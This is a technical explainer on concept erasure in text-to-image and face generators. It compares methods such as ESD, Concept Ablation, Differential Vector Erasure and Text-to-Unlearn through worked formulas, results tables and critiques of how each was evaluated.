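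ESD did much worse in a later comparison. In *Concept Corrector*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied it to Stable Diffusion v2.1, and the share of images containing nudity fell only from 61.5% to 45%, and the share containing birds from 89.5% to 80.5%. Their nudity test was harder because it used the I2P prompts that produced the most explicit images. For birds, they tuned the cross-attention layers, whereas Gandikota and colleagues recommend tuning the other layers to erase objects. The original figures may depend a good deal on the prompts and the choice of layers.

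### Several unrelated items in one text

The items in a target prompt can be unrelated. Meng and colleagues worked with six concepts: nudity, shocking content, birds, couches, and the styles of Van Gogh and Monet. They used Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting, with a target prompt that contained all six and some details of what counts as shocking.

Concept Corrector handles each concept separately and leaves the model's weights unchanged. At two points during generation, it estimates what the finished picture will look like and uses a vision-language model to check whether each concept appears in that estimate. If a concept does, the method redirects the cross-attention to a replacement text written for that concept. The replacement for nudity is "Covered from neck to toe in clothing", and for a bird it is a balloon.

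Meng and colleagues first tested user prompts for one concept at a time. They then had GPT-4o write 100 prompts that each contained at least two of the six concepts, and made two images from each prompt. The table shows the share of images in which a detector found the concept.

| Concept | One concept: original | One concept: Safe Latent Diffusion | One concept: Concept Corrector | Several: original | Several: Safe Latent Diffusion | Several: Concept Corrector |
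|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 61.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 20.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Shocking content | 95.0% | 42.0% | 37.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Bird | 89.5% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 38.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Couch | 92.5% | 67.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 99.5% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 47.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Monet's style | 99.0% | 45.5% | 3.5% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

On the single-concept prompts, the joint text removed nearly all nudity and most of Van Gogh, but left about two thirds of the birds and couches. The guidance formula allows such uneven removal because the encoder processes the whole list together and the model derives just one difference from it, ε(S) − ε(∅), where ∅ is the empty text. For example, if "bird" alone would add (1, 0) and "couch" alone (0, 1), the joint text might add (0.7, 0.2), and the developer can't directly control these shares.

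Safe Latent Diffusion seems to do much better when the user prompt contains several concepts, but this test was easier because the original model already left out most of what the prompts described, as generators tend to do with crowded prompts. For example, couches occur in 44 of the 100 prompts, but only 5.5% of the original model's images had a recognizable one. Concept Corrector still did better on everything except shocking content. Handling the concepts separately can't explain all of this advantage, since the method also checks the image as it forms and uses a prepared replacement for each concept.

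Removing concepts separately can also make a generator worse at drawing other things. Differential Vector Erasure computes one correction per concept, each from the same starting prediction, and adds them up, so the order makes no difference. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues removed three objects at once, a classifier recognized the removed objects in 3.5% of images, compared with 3.3% when they removed just one. However, recognition of the other objects fell from 86.3% to 71.7%.

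### The second choice of words: an anchor

ESD specifies what the model should move away from, but not what it should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) criticizes it for tending to turn the removed concept into something completely unrelated, and *CRCE* (2025) criticizes it for ignoring how the concept relates to others. Setting η to 0 in ESD's formula would make the target the model's prediction without text, which is the same as using an empty prompt as the anchor. A developer can also name the anchor in words.

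Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced this approach at about the same time as ESD. In their method, Concept Ablation, the developer supplies a broader or similar concept, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat, or "painting" for Van Gogh. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts that contain "cat", and the model makes 1,000 images from them. The procedure then changes "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt and trains the model to minimize

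$$\|\epsilon(x_t, \text{“a cute little cat”}) - \epsilon(x_t, \text{“a cute little Grumpy Cat”})\|,$$

holding the first prediction fixed so that only the second one moves. An extra term keeps ordinary cats intact, which is necessary because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". A variant pairs the Grumpy Cat prompts with pictures of random cats and applies the usual training loss. It learned more slowly and did more damage to related concepts. Both variants did less harm than a cruder method with no anchor, which simply increased the model's error on pictures of the target.

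*All but One* argues that Concept Ablation still affects nearby concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) showed that the size of this effect depends on the anchor. They tested 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. They removed one object from each group seven times, using a different anchor each time, and counted how often a classifier recognized each object in 500 new images.

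- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but it also removed the least. Replacing "garbage truck" with "waste collection vehicle" changes very little.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty text.
- A close relative that is not a synonym preserved the other concepts best in all five groups, apart from the ineffective synonyms. Examples are "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" and "moving van" for "garbage truck".

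Using the broader term as the anchor, "dog" for "English springer", did more damage than using the close relative. With any anchor, the damage was mainly to the removed object's group. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small housing for church bells. The original model drew each correctly only about 60% of the time, and the edited model drew them less well whichever object the researchers removed.

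Bui and colleagues then automated the choice. Their method looks for the anchor a that makes the following sum as large as possible, while training adjusts the weights to make it small:

$$\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(a)\|^2 + \beta\,\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(a) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(a)\|^2$$

The first term is large when the anchor looks different from the target c, which rules out synonyms. The second term is large when training has disturbed the anchor, which mostly happens when the anchor is closely related to c. β balances the two terms. For "nudity", the search passed through anchors such as "model", "drawing" and "toy".

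After the new method removed five objects at once, a classifier recognized the other five in 73.6% of images, close to the original model's 78.0%. The figure was 44.2% for Concept Ablation and 41.2% for ESD. All three methods removed the targets from at least 95% of images. The anchor may not explain the whole difference, since the new method can also blend several words into one anchor.

A close relative is a sensible anchor if success is measured by a classifier that counts only springers, but it may not suit the purpose of the removal. For example, a company that removes a living artist's style is unlikely to want to replace it with the style of that artist's nearest rival.

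### Anchors in flow-matching models

Newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy grid towards a picture, instead of predicting noise, and training encourages nearly straight paths. Older negative guidance works poorly on these models. On FLUX.1-dev, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues counted 605 exposed body parts in the I2P images without any correction and 362 with Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting. Other settings lowered the count to 218 but blurred the pictures.

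Differential Vector Erasure steers these models with the anchor as part of the calculation. It takes the difference between the velocities for the anchor a and the target c, and measures how far the velocity for the user prompt p points along it:

$$\Delta v = v(a) - v(c), \qquad s = \frac{v(p)\cdot\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}$$

A strongly negative s means that the picture is heading for the target. If s falls below a threshold τ, the method adds γ(τ − s) times the unit vector along Δv. Suppose v(a) = (3, 1) and v(c) = (0, 5). Then Δv = (3, −4), with length 5. For a user velocity of (1, 4), s = (3 − 16)/5 = −2.6. With τ = −1 and γ = 1, the correction is 1.6 × (0.6, −0.8). Adding it to the user velocity gives (1.96, 2.72) and raises s to −1. The researchers use γ = 3, which pushes well past the threshold towards the anchor. This left 146 exposed body parts. The time per image rose from about 5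 to 16 seconds because the model must compute two more velocities at each step.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues normally choose the broader category as the anchor, as Kumari and colleagues did. If no broader category is obvious, they use something similar but clearly distinct. The anchor is "dressed" for nudity and "a painting" for any painter. They also had a language model, GPT-5.3, choose anchors by similar rules. The table gives some of the results, with the share of images in which a classifier still recognized the removed object.

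| Target | No removal | Anchor chosen by the researchers | Anchor chosen by GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 65% | dog: 0% | cat: 0% |
| Church | 70% | building: 0% | temple: 10% |
| French horn | 100% | instrument: 5% | brass instrument: 25% |
| Parachute | 95% | cloth: 0% | umbrella: 5% |
| Gas pump | 100% | pump: 10% | vending machine: 0% |

The average over all twelve objects was 3.3% with the researchers' anchors and 6.7% with the language model's, and both sets preserved other objects about equally well. Each figure in the table is based on only 20 images, so a single image accounts for 5%. "Brass instrument" is the clearest failure, probably because it is too close in meaning to "French horn" to change what the model draws.

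The preference for broader categories as anchors conflicts with Bui and colleagues' finding that close relatives of the target do less damage. But the two methods use the anchor differently. Bui and colleagues train the model to draw the anchor whenever someone asks for the target, whereas Differential Vector Erasure needs only the direction from one to the other and corrects only pictures that are moving toward the target. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also didn't systematically compare broad anchors with close relatives.

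A broader word can also fail because of what the generator tends to draw for it, which a dictionary definition would not show. The instructions to GPT-5.3 warn against using "pet" as an anchor for "dog", because a generator asked for a pet will very likely draw a dog.

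## Text-to-Unlearn: how a prompt changes a face generator that takes no text

Erased Stable Diffusion and its successors rely on the model's own response to a text prompt. Text-to-Unlearn alters StyleGAN2, the improved version of StyleGAN. This model takes no text, so the developer needs another way to find the codes that produce purple hair and to show what those faces should look like without it.

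### Sorting pictures by hand

Earlier methods got this information from people. Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, have a user look at faces from the generator and select those with the unwanted feature. The procedure averages the latent codes of the selected faces and subtracts the average code of the others. The result, z_e, is a direction in the space of codes that runs from "without the feature" to "with it". A new code z counts as having the feature if its projection onto z_e, the distance it reaches in that direction, is at least a threshold t. For such codes, training minimizes

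$$\|g(z) - f\big(z - (\mathrm{proj}(z) - t)\,z_e\big)\|_1,$$

where f is the original generator and g the copy that changes. If z_e = (1, 0) and t = 0.5, the code (1.4, 0.3) has a projection of 1.4, so g learns to answer it with the face that f makes from (0.5, 0.3). For codes below the threshold, g learns to reproduce f's picture unchanged. On StyleGAN this lowered the share of faces with bangs from 4.48% to 0.26%, and the share with glasses from 6.16% to 0.19%.

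Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt then Unlearn*, also start from pictures that a user has marked, but look for a direction in the generator's weights. They train a copy of the generator on the unwanted pictures until it makes only pictures of that kind, such as bald people. They then train the original generator on the remaining pictures, with an extra penalty that grows as its weights approach those of the copy. Moving the weights directly away from the copy's also suppresses the unwanted feature, but it damages the generated pictures.

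In their main experiments, both groups used a classifier instead of human users to sort the generated faces: 5,000 for Moon and colleagues and 1,000 for Tiwary and colleagues. Only 2.1% of the faces from Moon and colleagues' StyleGAN wore hats, so 1,000 of them would include about 21. Rarer features require more faces, and each new feature requires sorting the faces again.

### Making the examples with StyleCLIP

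Text-to-Unlearn avoids the sorting by adding the feature to faces that lack it. It does this with the latent mapper, a tool from *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) that edits faces according to a text. The mapper is a small network trained for one phrase. It takes the code w of a face and returns a step M(w), and the unchanged StyleGAN2 generates the edited face from w + M(w).

The mapper has three parts, which adjust the codes for the coarse, medium and fine layers of StyleGAN2. A developer can leave out a part, such as the fine one to keep the colours the same.

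For a phrase p, training minimizes

$$D_{\text{CLIP}}\big(G(w + M(w)),\, p\big) + \lambda_{L2}\|M(w)\| + \lambda_{ID}\,\mathcal{L}_{ID}.$$

D_CLIP is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the edited picture and the phrase, so the first term makes the picture match the text. The second term keeps the step short. The third is one minus the similarity between the faces before and after the edit, as measured by ArcFace, a face-recognition network. Patashnik and colleagues usually set λ_L2 to 0.8 and λ_ID to 0.1. Training took 10 to 12 hours per phrase on one graphics card, after which each edit took 75 milliseconds.

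One phrase can change two properties. Patashnik and colleagues trained four mappers, one for each combination of straight or curly and long or short hair, and each produced the expected hairstyle in their example pictures.

### Changing the generator with StyleGAN-NADA

The mapper changes codes but not the generator's weights. To change the weights, Text-to-Unlearn borrows from *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021), which used only text to turn a generator of one kind of picture into a generator of another, such as dogs into cats.

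Gal and colleagues found that training the generator to maximize the CLIP similarity between its pictures and the word "cat" fails. The generator learns small pixel changes that raise the CLIP score without making a better cat. Nothing in the loss keeps the pictures varied either, so the best solution could even be a generator that always draws the same high-scoring picture.

Their remedy is to specify the direction of the change instead of its end point. They keep a frozen copy of the generator beside the one they train and feed both the same codes. With E_T and E_I for CLIP's text and image encoders, the directional loss is

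$$\Delta T = E_T(\text{“cat”}) - E_T(\text{“dog”}), \qquad \Delta I = E_I(G_{\text{train}}(w)) - E_I(G_{\text{frozen}}(w)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{direction}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}.$$

The loss is 0 if each picture has moved exactly in the direction from "dog" to "cat", and 2 if it has moved the opposite way. A generator that draws only one cat has a high loss, because the lines from many different dogs to a single cat point in different directions.

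To avoid disturbing too much of the network, Gal and colleagues also choose which layers to train. They give each layer its own copy of the code, adjust the copies to make the picture match the target text better, and see which copies changed most. They then train only the corresponding layers for one step before selecting again. For small changes of shape, such as turning a person into a werewolf, they trained 12 of the 18 layers at a time. The part of StyleGAN2 that draws the picture has 24 million weights, according to *HyperDomainNet* (2022), a later method for adapting generators.

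A direction between two texts can contain associations that the developer didn't intend. When Gal and colleagues used the word "doctor" on a face generator, the faces became male and resembled David Tennant, who played the lead in the television series *Doctor Who*. Both problems disappeared when they replaced the text direction with the direction from the average embedding of the generator's own pictures to that of a few example photographs. Text-to-Unlearn also uses a direction between pictures, but it generates the pictures from the target prompt.

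### Phase 1: measuring what the phrase adds

Nagasubramaniam and colleagues first train a latent mapper M_p for the target prompt, such as "purple hair". They train it on codes sampled from the generator, so they need no photographs. The edited code is

$$\hat{w} = w + \delta\,M_p(w),$$

where δ is a step size that they set separately for each phrase.

They then sample eight codes and draw two faces from each, one from w and one from ŵ. The embedding of the first face, subtracted from that of the second, measures what the edit added in CLIP's image space. The average of these differences is the reference direction:

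$$i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\big[E_I(G_f(\hat{w}_k)) - E_I(G_f(w_k))\big]$$

G_f is the frozen generator. Since each pair begins with the same face, properties the edit doesn't change, such as pose or background, should mostly cancel out. Averaging also reduces the influence of anything unusual about a single edit. *HyperDomainNet* describes how, without such averaging, a direction taken from one target picture can make the adapted generator lose variety and produce images too close to that picture.

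The procedure also avoids the problem with negation. A text direction for removing a feature would need a phrase for the face without it, and CLIP handles phrases like "no purple hair" poorly. The procedure instead uses the unedited faces as examples of faces without the feature.

### Phase 2: training a copy against the original

Training starts with two identical generators, the frozen G_f and a copy G_t that will change. Each step proceeds as follows:

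1. The layer selection from StyleGAN-NADA picks the layers of G_t that are most relevant to the target prompt.
2. The procedure samples new codes w, and the mapper turns them into edited codes ŵ.
3. Both generators draw a picture from each ŵ. The frozen one produces a face with purple hair, x_f, and so does the changing one at first. Its picture is x_t.
4. The loss compares the two pictures, and the selected layers of G_t change to reduce it.

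The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(1 - \frac{i \cdot j}{\|i\|\,\|j\|}\Big) + \lambda_{ID}\,\mathcal{L}_{ID}(x_t, x_f) + \lambda_{LPIPS}\,\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}(x_t, x_f), \qquad j = E_I(x_t) - E_I(x_f)$$

The first is the directional loss, with the reference direction i from phase 1 in place of the text direction. The second again uses ArcFace to keep the person recognizable. The third, LPIPS, measures how different two pictures look by comparing an image-recognition network's internal responses to them.

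The last two terms partly work against the first, since they keep x_t similar to a picture that does have purple hair. Their weights are therefore low (for most features, λ_ID is 0.004 and λ_LPIPS is 0.1), while the directional term can be as large as 2. The last two terms are still needed because a cosine depends only on direction. The directional term is the same for a small step and a huge step in the same direction, and only the other two terms penalize the huge step more.

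The cosine is also undefined at the first step, when the two generators are identical and j is zero, so an implementation has to add a tiny perturbation to get started.

A simpler method drops the reference direction and only pushes x_t away from the words "purple hair" in CLIP's space. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues use this as their baseline. A picture can become less like "purple hair" in many ways, including by distorting the face, so the method has a weakness similar to the one Gal and colleagues found in the plain CLIP loss.

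Text-to-Unlearn's training signal constrains the generator less than Moon and colleagues' does, in two ways. Moon and colleagues give the generator a complete picture to reproduce for each code. Text-to-Unlearn could do something similar with the unedited counterpart of each edited face, but it uses only the average difference between edited and unedited faces. This should make it less sensitive to a few bad edits, but it does not specify exactly which face should replace the old one. Moon and colleagues also train on codes without the feature, to keep those faces the same. Text-to-Unlearn computes its loss only on edited codes, so it has no separate term for ordinary faces and relies on the two similarity terms and the choice of layers to preserve them.

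### The sign of the directional loss

As published, the directional loss points the wrong way. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues define i as the embedding with the feature minus the embedding without it, and j as the changing generator's output minus the frozen generator's. The frozen generator's picture already has purple hair, so removing that feature makes j point away from i.

Two dimensions are enough to check this. Suppose that a face has the embedding (1, 0) with brown hair and (0.6, 0.8) after the mapper has made the hair purple. Then

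$$i = (0.6, 0.8) - (1, 0) = (-0.4, 0.8).$$

If unlearning works perfectly, the changing generator draws the brown-haired face from the edited code, and

$$j = (1, 0) - (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, -0.8).$$

The two vectors are exact opposites, so their cosine is −1 and the loss is 1 − (−1) = 2, the highest possible value. Suppose the generator instead makes the hair even more purple, and its picture has the embedding (0.28, 0.96). Then j = (−0.32, 0.16), the cosine with i is 0.8, and the loss is only 0.2. Minimizing the published formula would therefore strengthen the feature.

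Reversing one of the two differences fixes the formula. If the reference direction i is calculated as "without minus with", it becomes (0.4, −0.8), and the loss is 0 for the brown-haired face and 1.8 for the more purple one. Reversing j instead would have the same effect, but reversing both would bring the error back.

The slip may come from adapting StyleGAN-NADA's formula, which computes the direction as target minus source, where the target is what the generator should produce. In unlearning, the target is what the generator should stop producing, so the same subtraction gives the opposite result. Moon and colleagues' direction also runs from "without" the feature to "with" it, but their formula subtracts that direction from the latent code. The Text-to-Unlearn implementation presumably has the right sign, since the published pictures show faces that have lost the feature.

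### Removing a person

When the target prompt names a person, such as "Taylor Swift", Nagasubramaniam and colleagues set λ_ID to 0, both when they train the mapper and when they change the generator. Otherwise, the ArcFace term would preserve the face that training is supposed to remove. They leave the LPIPS weight unchanged.

The destination is also different. Removing purple hair should return each face to roughly what it was before the edit, whereas for a person the method directs the output toward the generator's average face. This is the face that G_f draws from the mean code w̄. For the loss to reward movement toward it, the reference direction has to start at the edited faces:

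$$i_{\text{person}} = E_I(G_f(\bar{w})) - E_I(G_f(\hat{w}))$$

A mapper again produces the edited codes, this time one that makes any face look like Taylor Swift. Naming a person works only if CLIP associates the name with a face, which limits the method to people who are well known online. Later work on face generators identifies the person by a photograph instead. *LEGATO* (2026) starts from a single picture, which a separate network converts into a latent code, so it can also be used for private individuals. *SUGAR* (2025) removes several people at once and gives each their own replacement face.

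### The generator unlearns the mapper's version of the phrase

The procedure uses the target prompt to help select the layers and to train the mapper. The loss that changes the generator's weights contains only image embeddings and no text, so the generator unlearns whatever change the mapper makes to a face when given the prompt.

The generator can unlearn less than the phrase covers. For "surprised", the mapper produces faces with open mouths, although people also show surprise with raised eyebrows or wide eyes. A generator trained on these examples learns to undo open-mouthed surprise. It undoes other expressions of surprise only if they lie in a similar direction in CLIP's space.

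The edit can also make changes that the phrase doesn't mention. Gal and colleagues used latent mappers to complete some of their changes from dogs to other animals, and found that the mappers occasionally opened the animals' mouths and enlarged their tongues. If a mapper for human faces added something similar in most of its edits, the average in phase 1 would contain it, and phase 2 would train the generator to remove it along with the intended feature. *Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate* (2021), which proposes a different way of editing faces by text, argues that the mapper's loss can't distinguish a clean edit from one that also changes other attributes.

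Some phrases hardly work. Patashnik and colleagues' mapper failed to remove wrinkles when given "without wrinkles", though another of their editing methods succeeded. If a mapper can't produce a feature, phase 1 has no useful difference to measure.

Even a good mapper produces only some of the codes that lead to a feature. Patashnik and colleagues compared the steps that one mapper takes for different faces and found that they point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.73 for purple hair, 0.79 for "surprised" and 0.84 for curly hair. This suggests that one average direction is a reasonable summary of the edits for a phrase. It may also mean that training covers a fairly narrow range of codes. Faces that have purple hair without the mapper could come from elsewhere in the space, and removing the feature from them depends on how well the change in the weights generalizes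 to those codes.

For a multi-attribute prompt, the outcome also depends on the faces in the sample. Suppose that the first coordinate of CLIP's space measured curls and the second length, and that the mapper for "curly long hair" added 0.4 of whatever was missing. A face with short straight hair would change by (0.4, 0.4), but one with long straight hair only by (0.4, 0), because its hair is already long. If the eight sampled faces include two of the first kind and six of the second, the average change is

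$$\frac{2 \times (0.4, 0.4) + 6 \times (0.4, 0)}{8} = (0.4, 0.1).$$

The reference direction then mostly represents curls, so reversing it mostly straightens hair. With eight short-haired faces, the direction would be (0.4, 0.4), and reversing it would shorten hair as much as straighten it. Real embeddings don't separate curl and length so neatly, but the example shows that the same three words can lead to different removals.

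The training also doesn't determine which of the three readings of "curly long hair" applies. The edited faces are all meant to have hair that is both curly and long, and the loss includes no examples of short curls or long straight hair to keep or remove. Whether the generator can still produce those depends on how far the change spreads.

### Settings chosen for each phrase

The table gives some of the values that Nagasubramaniam and colleagues set separately for each target prompt. The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each step of phase 2, and the identity weight is λ_ID in that phase.

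| Target prompt | Step size δ | Parts of the mapper | Learning rate | Identity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple hair | 0.1 | coarse, medium, fine | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Spectacles | 0.9 | coarse, medium | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Curly long hair | 0.8 | coarse, medium | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Mohawk hairstyle | 0.8 | coarse, medium | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Bobcut hairstyle | 0.3 | coarse, medium | 0.008 | 0.004 |
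| Surprised | 0.5 | coarse, medium, fine | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Angry | 0.3 | coarse, medium, fine | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Taylor Swift | 0.1 | coarse, medium, fine | 0.008 | 0 |

The phase 2 settings are nearly the same for every edit, and spectacles are the only exception among the features. Most of the adjustment is in the mapper. Its step size varies ninefold and differs considerably even between two haircuts, the mohawk and the bob. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues usually leave out the mapper's fine part if the edit needs no change of colour, but they keep it for "surprised" and "angry", which don't obviously need one.

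Before using an untested phrase for unlearning, a developer would presumably have to look at the mapper's edited faces and adjust the step size until the faces showed the intended feature.

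## "Curly long hair", "surprised" and "angry": what the Text-to-Unlearn tests show

A developer can give Text-to-Unlearn any phrase, so checking the results by counting the faces that have a feature before and after unlearning would require a separate classifier for every phrase. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues instead measured how well the generator's pictures matched the target prompt for nine features and expressions.

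For each prompt, the Text-to-Unlearn tests used 1,000 faces from the original generator and 1,000 from the altered one, all made from latent codes that a mapper had edited to add the feature. Most of the original generator's faces show the feature. Another 1,000 faces, made from random codes, indicate how the phrase scores when the feature hasn't been added. The tests were repeated with 1,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, which an encoder first converted into latent codes. They also included the simple baseline, which only pushes pictures away from the phrase in CLIP's space.

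### Three scorers and one ratio

Two of the three scorers compute VQAScore, the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows the phrase. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) proposed this score in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* because CLIP's text encoder often ignores how words fit together, and can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. On Winoground, a test in which a metric has to match two pictures with two captions, CLIP similarity got everything right in 7.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people. VQAScore did two to five times as well as CLIP-type measures.

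The two versions use different models to answer the question. LLaVA-1.5 processes the picture before the question, so the question can't influence how the model encodes the picture. Lin and colleagues built CLIP-FlanT5 to let the picture and the question influence each other. The third scorer is the matching score from BLIP-2, another model trained on images and text. It estimates whether a picture and a text belong together.

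Nagasubramaniam and colleagues condense each scorer's results into a "degree of unlearning":

$$\gamma = \frac{W_1(A,B)}{W_1(B,R)}$$

B is the set of scores before unlearning, A the set after it, and R the scores of the random faces. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which the scores in one set must move to match those in the other. If two sets have the same shape, it equals the difference between their means. With means of 0.80 before, 0.35 after and 0.20 for random faces, and equal shapes,

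$$\gamma = \frac{0.80 - 0.35}{0.80 - 0.20} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75.$$

The scores have moved three quarters of the distance to those of random faces.

The ratio ignores direction, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.95 would give 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 even though the feature had become stronger. The average scores did fall for the four features where the researchers report them. A badly distorted face also matches the phrase less well, so a high degree of unlearning is a good result only if the pictures are still good.

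### The scores

The table gives the degree of unlearning on generated faces, with the baseline's result in brackets.

| Target prompt | CLIP-FlanT5 | LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curly long hair | 0.85 (0.36) | 0.73 (0.32) | 0.99 (0.48) |
| Surprised | 0.76 (0.50) | 0.70 (0.31) | 0.78 (0.42) |
| Angry | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.81 (0.17) |
| Purple hair | 0.74 (0.26) | 0.88 (0.46) | 0.77 (0.39) |
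| Spectacles | 0.73 (0.03) | 0.87 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.16) |
| Afro hairstyle | 0.89 (0.62) | 0.96 (0.59) | 0.99 (0.51) |
| Makeup | 0.89 (0.14) | 0.86 (0.12) | 0.51 (0.18) |
| Mohawk hairstyle | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.88 (0.84) | 0.65 (0.65) |
| Bobcut hairstyle | 0.70 (0.69) | 0.39 (0.35) | 0.40 (0.36) |

"Curly long hair" did better than the average of the nine prompts with CLIP-FlanT5 (0.78) and BLIP-2 (0.75), and slightly worse with LLaVA-1.5 (0.79). On this measure, a phrase with two properties was no harder to remove than a phrase with one.

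Nagasubramaniam and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that their method outperforms the baseline for all prompts. The two methods have the same BLIP-2 score for the mohawk, and the lead for the bob is between 0.01 and 0.04, which means little without margins of error. The result for the bob is also weak in itself, since its score is 0.40 or lower with two of the scorers.

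On the celebrity photographs, "curly long hair" scored 0.98, 0.88 and 0.98 with the three scorers, listed in the table's order. "Surprised" scored 0.72, 0.73 and 0.95, and "angry" scored 0.82, 0.92 and 0.96. Spectacles scored 0.55, 0.64 and 0.29, much worse than on generated faces.

Text-to-Unlearn scored higher on the photographs than on generated faces in 18 of the 27 comparisons, even though training used only generated faces. The baseline also scored higher on the photographs, in 24 of 27 comparisons, so they may be an easier test, possibly because the mapper's edits are weaker on encoded photographs and leave less to undo. The high scores on photographs are therefore not strong evidence that the unlearning generalizes.

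### Expressions

The results for "surprised" measure the phrase "surprised with mouth open". Nagasubramaniam and colleagues changed the caption for scoring because the mapper's surprised faces have open mouths and the question-answering models respond better to a detailed description. They kept the target prompts for all the other features. Changing the caption makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the mapper's edit has stopped working.

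But the caption reduces surprise to one visible sign, an open mouth. A surprised face with a closed mouth would match it poorly both before and after unlearning. The score also doesn't measure whether the generator still draws people who open their mouths to laugh or sing. The results support the claim that open-mouthed surprise became much rarer among the edited faces, but they don't establish whether other expressions of surprise did.

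The test for "angry" used that word as the caption, so its results are easier to interpret, although CLIP-FlanT5 scored the removal much lower than the other two scorers did. The baseline hardly removed anger, and training it harder did not solve the problem because it distorted the faces.

Tests of expression removal are rare in other papers too. In *Feature Unlearning for Generative Models via Implicit Feedback*, an early version of the work on hand-sorted faces, Moon, Cho and Kim (2023) used a smile to explain the task. Given a smiling man in a hat, the altered generator should draw the same man in the same hat without the smile. They never tested this example. The face features they removed were bangs and beards, and later also hats and glasses.

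*GrOCE* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the removal of "smile" from a diffusion model, but its method only steers the model, by editing the user prompt's embedding. It also deliberately broadens the target word to include related words, whereas the "surprised" test narrows the word to one sign. The method links words whose text embeddings are similar, then selects up to eight that lie within two links of the target. For "bear", the selection includes "grizzly" and "panda".

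The method then subtracts the selected words from each vector p in the user prompt:

$$\pi(p) = p - \sum_v \alpha_v \langle p, e_v\rangle\, e_v$$

Here e_v is the embedding of a selected word, scaled to length 1, and the weights α_v add up to 1. Suppose the selection for "smile" contained only "smile", at (1, 0), and "grin", at (0.8, 0.6), each with a weight of 0.5. If a user's prompt contained "smile", the method would subtract 0.5 × (1, 0) and 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) from that word's embedding. That leaves (0.18, −0.24), which is 30% as long as the original vector.

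The evidence for "smile" is a set of example pictures for the prompt "A man is smiling". Han and colleagues give scores for cartoon characters, painters' styles and themes such as violence, but none for an expression. They also don't show which words the method selected for "smile", so it is unclear whether grins and laughter would disappear too.

### What else changed in the generator

For "angry", Nagasubramaniam and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Lower values are better. After 800 training steps, FID was 6.98 for Text-to-Unlearn and 49.1 for the baseline, based on 10,000 pictures from each altered generator, so Text-to-Unlearn did far less damage. The researchers also say that longer training won't reduce quality, because the change follows a direction computed in advance. A result from one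 prompt at one stage of training is weak evidence for that, and fixing the direction doesn't limit how far the pictures can move along it.

A separate Text-to-Unlearn test removed four features one at a time and measured how each removal affected all four. It used 400 faces per feature and CLIP-FlanT5 as the scorer. The table shows the change in the average score.

| Feature removed | Change in its own score | Change in the other three scores |
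|---|---|---|
| Surprised | −20% | afro −1.1%, spectacles +1%, purple hair −0.4% |
| Spectacles | −30.4% | afro −1%, surprised +1%, purple hair −0.4% |
| Afro hairstyle | −44.8% | surprised +0.8%, spectacles +0.7%, purple hair −0.7% |
| Purple hair | −60% | afro −0.2%, surprised −0.2%, spectacles +1.2% |

No other feature changed by more than 1.2%. That is a good result, but the four features have little in common. It would be harder to remove one feature without affecting a similar one, such as removing purple hair but keeping blue hair, or removing surprise but keeping fear. This test does not include "curly long hair" or "angry".

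The score for "surprised" fell by only 20%, yet the degree of unlearning measured with the same scorer was 0.76. Both figures are possible if random faces already score high. If the two tests used comparable faces and scores fell by roughly the same amount across faces, then 20% is 0.76 of the gap between edited and random faces, and the whole gap is 20/0.76, or about 26% of the starting score. Random faces would therefore score about 74% as high as faces edited to look surprised. The same calculation gives 58% for spectacles, 50% for the afro and 19% for purple hair. Many ordinary portraits may show open mouths, or the scorer may give high scores too readily. In either case, the high degree of unlearning for "surprised" reflects a fairly small change in the score.

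Moon and colleagues looked for side effects more directly. Thirteen participants marked which faces had glasses, and the researchers then removed glasses from a StyleGAN for each participant. The participants compared images generated from the same latent codes before and after the removal. They found that only the glasses had changed in 45% of pairs, one or two other features had also changed in 43%, and more than two had in 12%. The researchers attribute the other changes to a link between glasses and age in the training photographs. Text-to-Unlearn's cross-feature test also includes glasses, but it wouldn't detect faces becoming younger.

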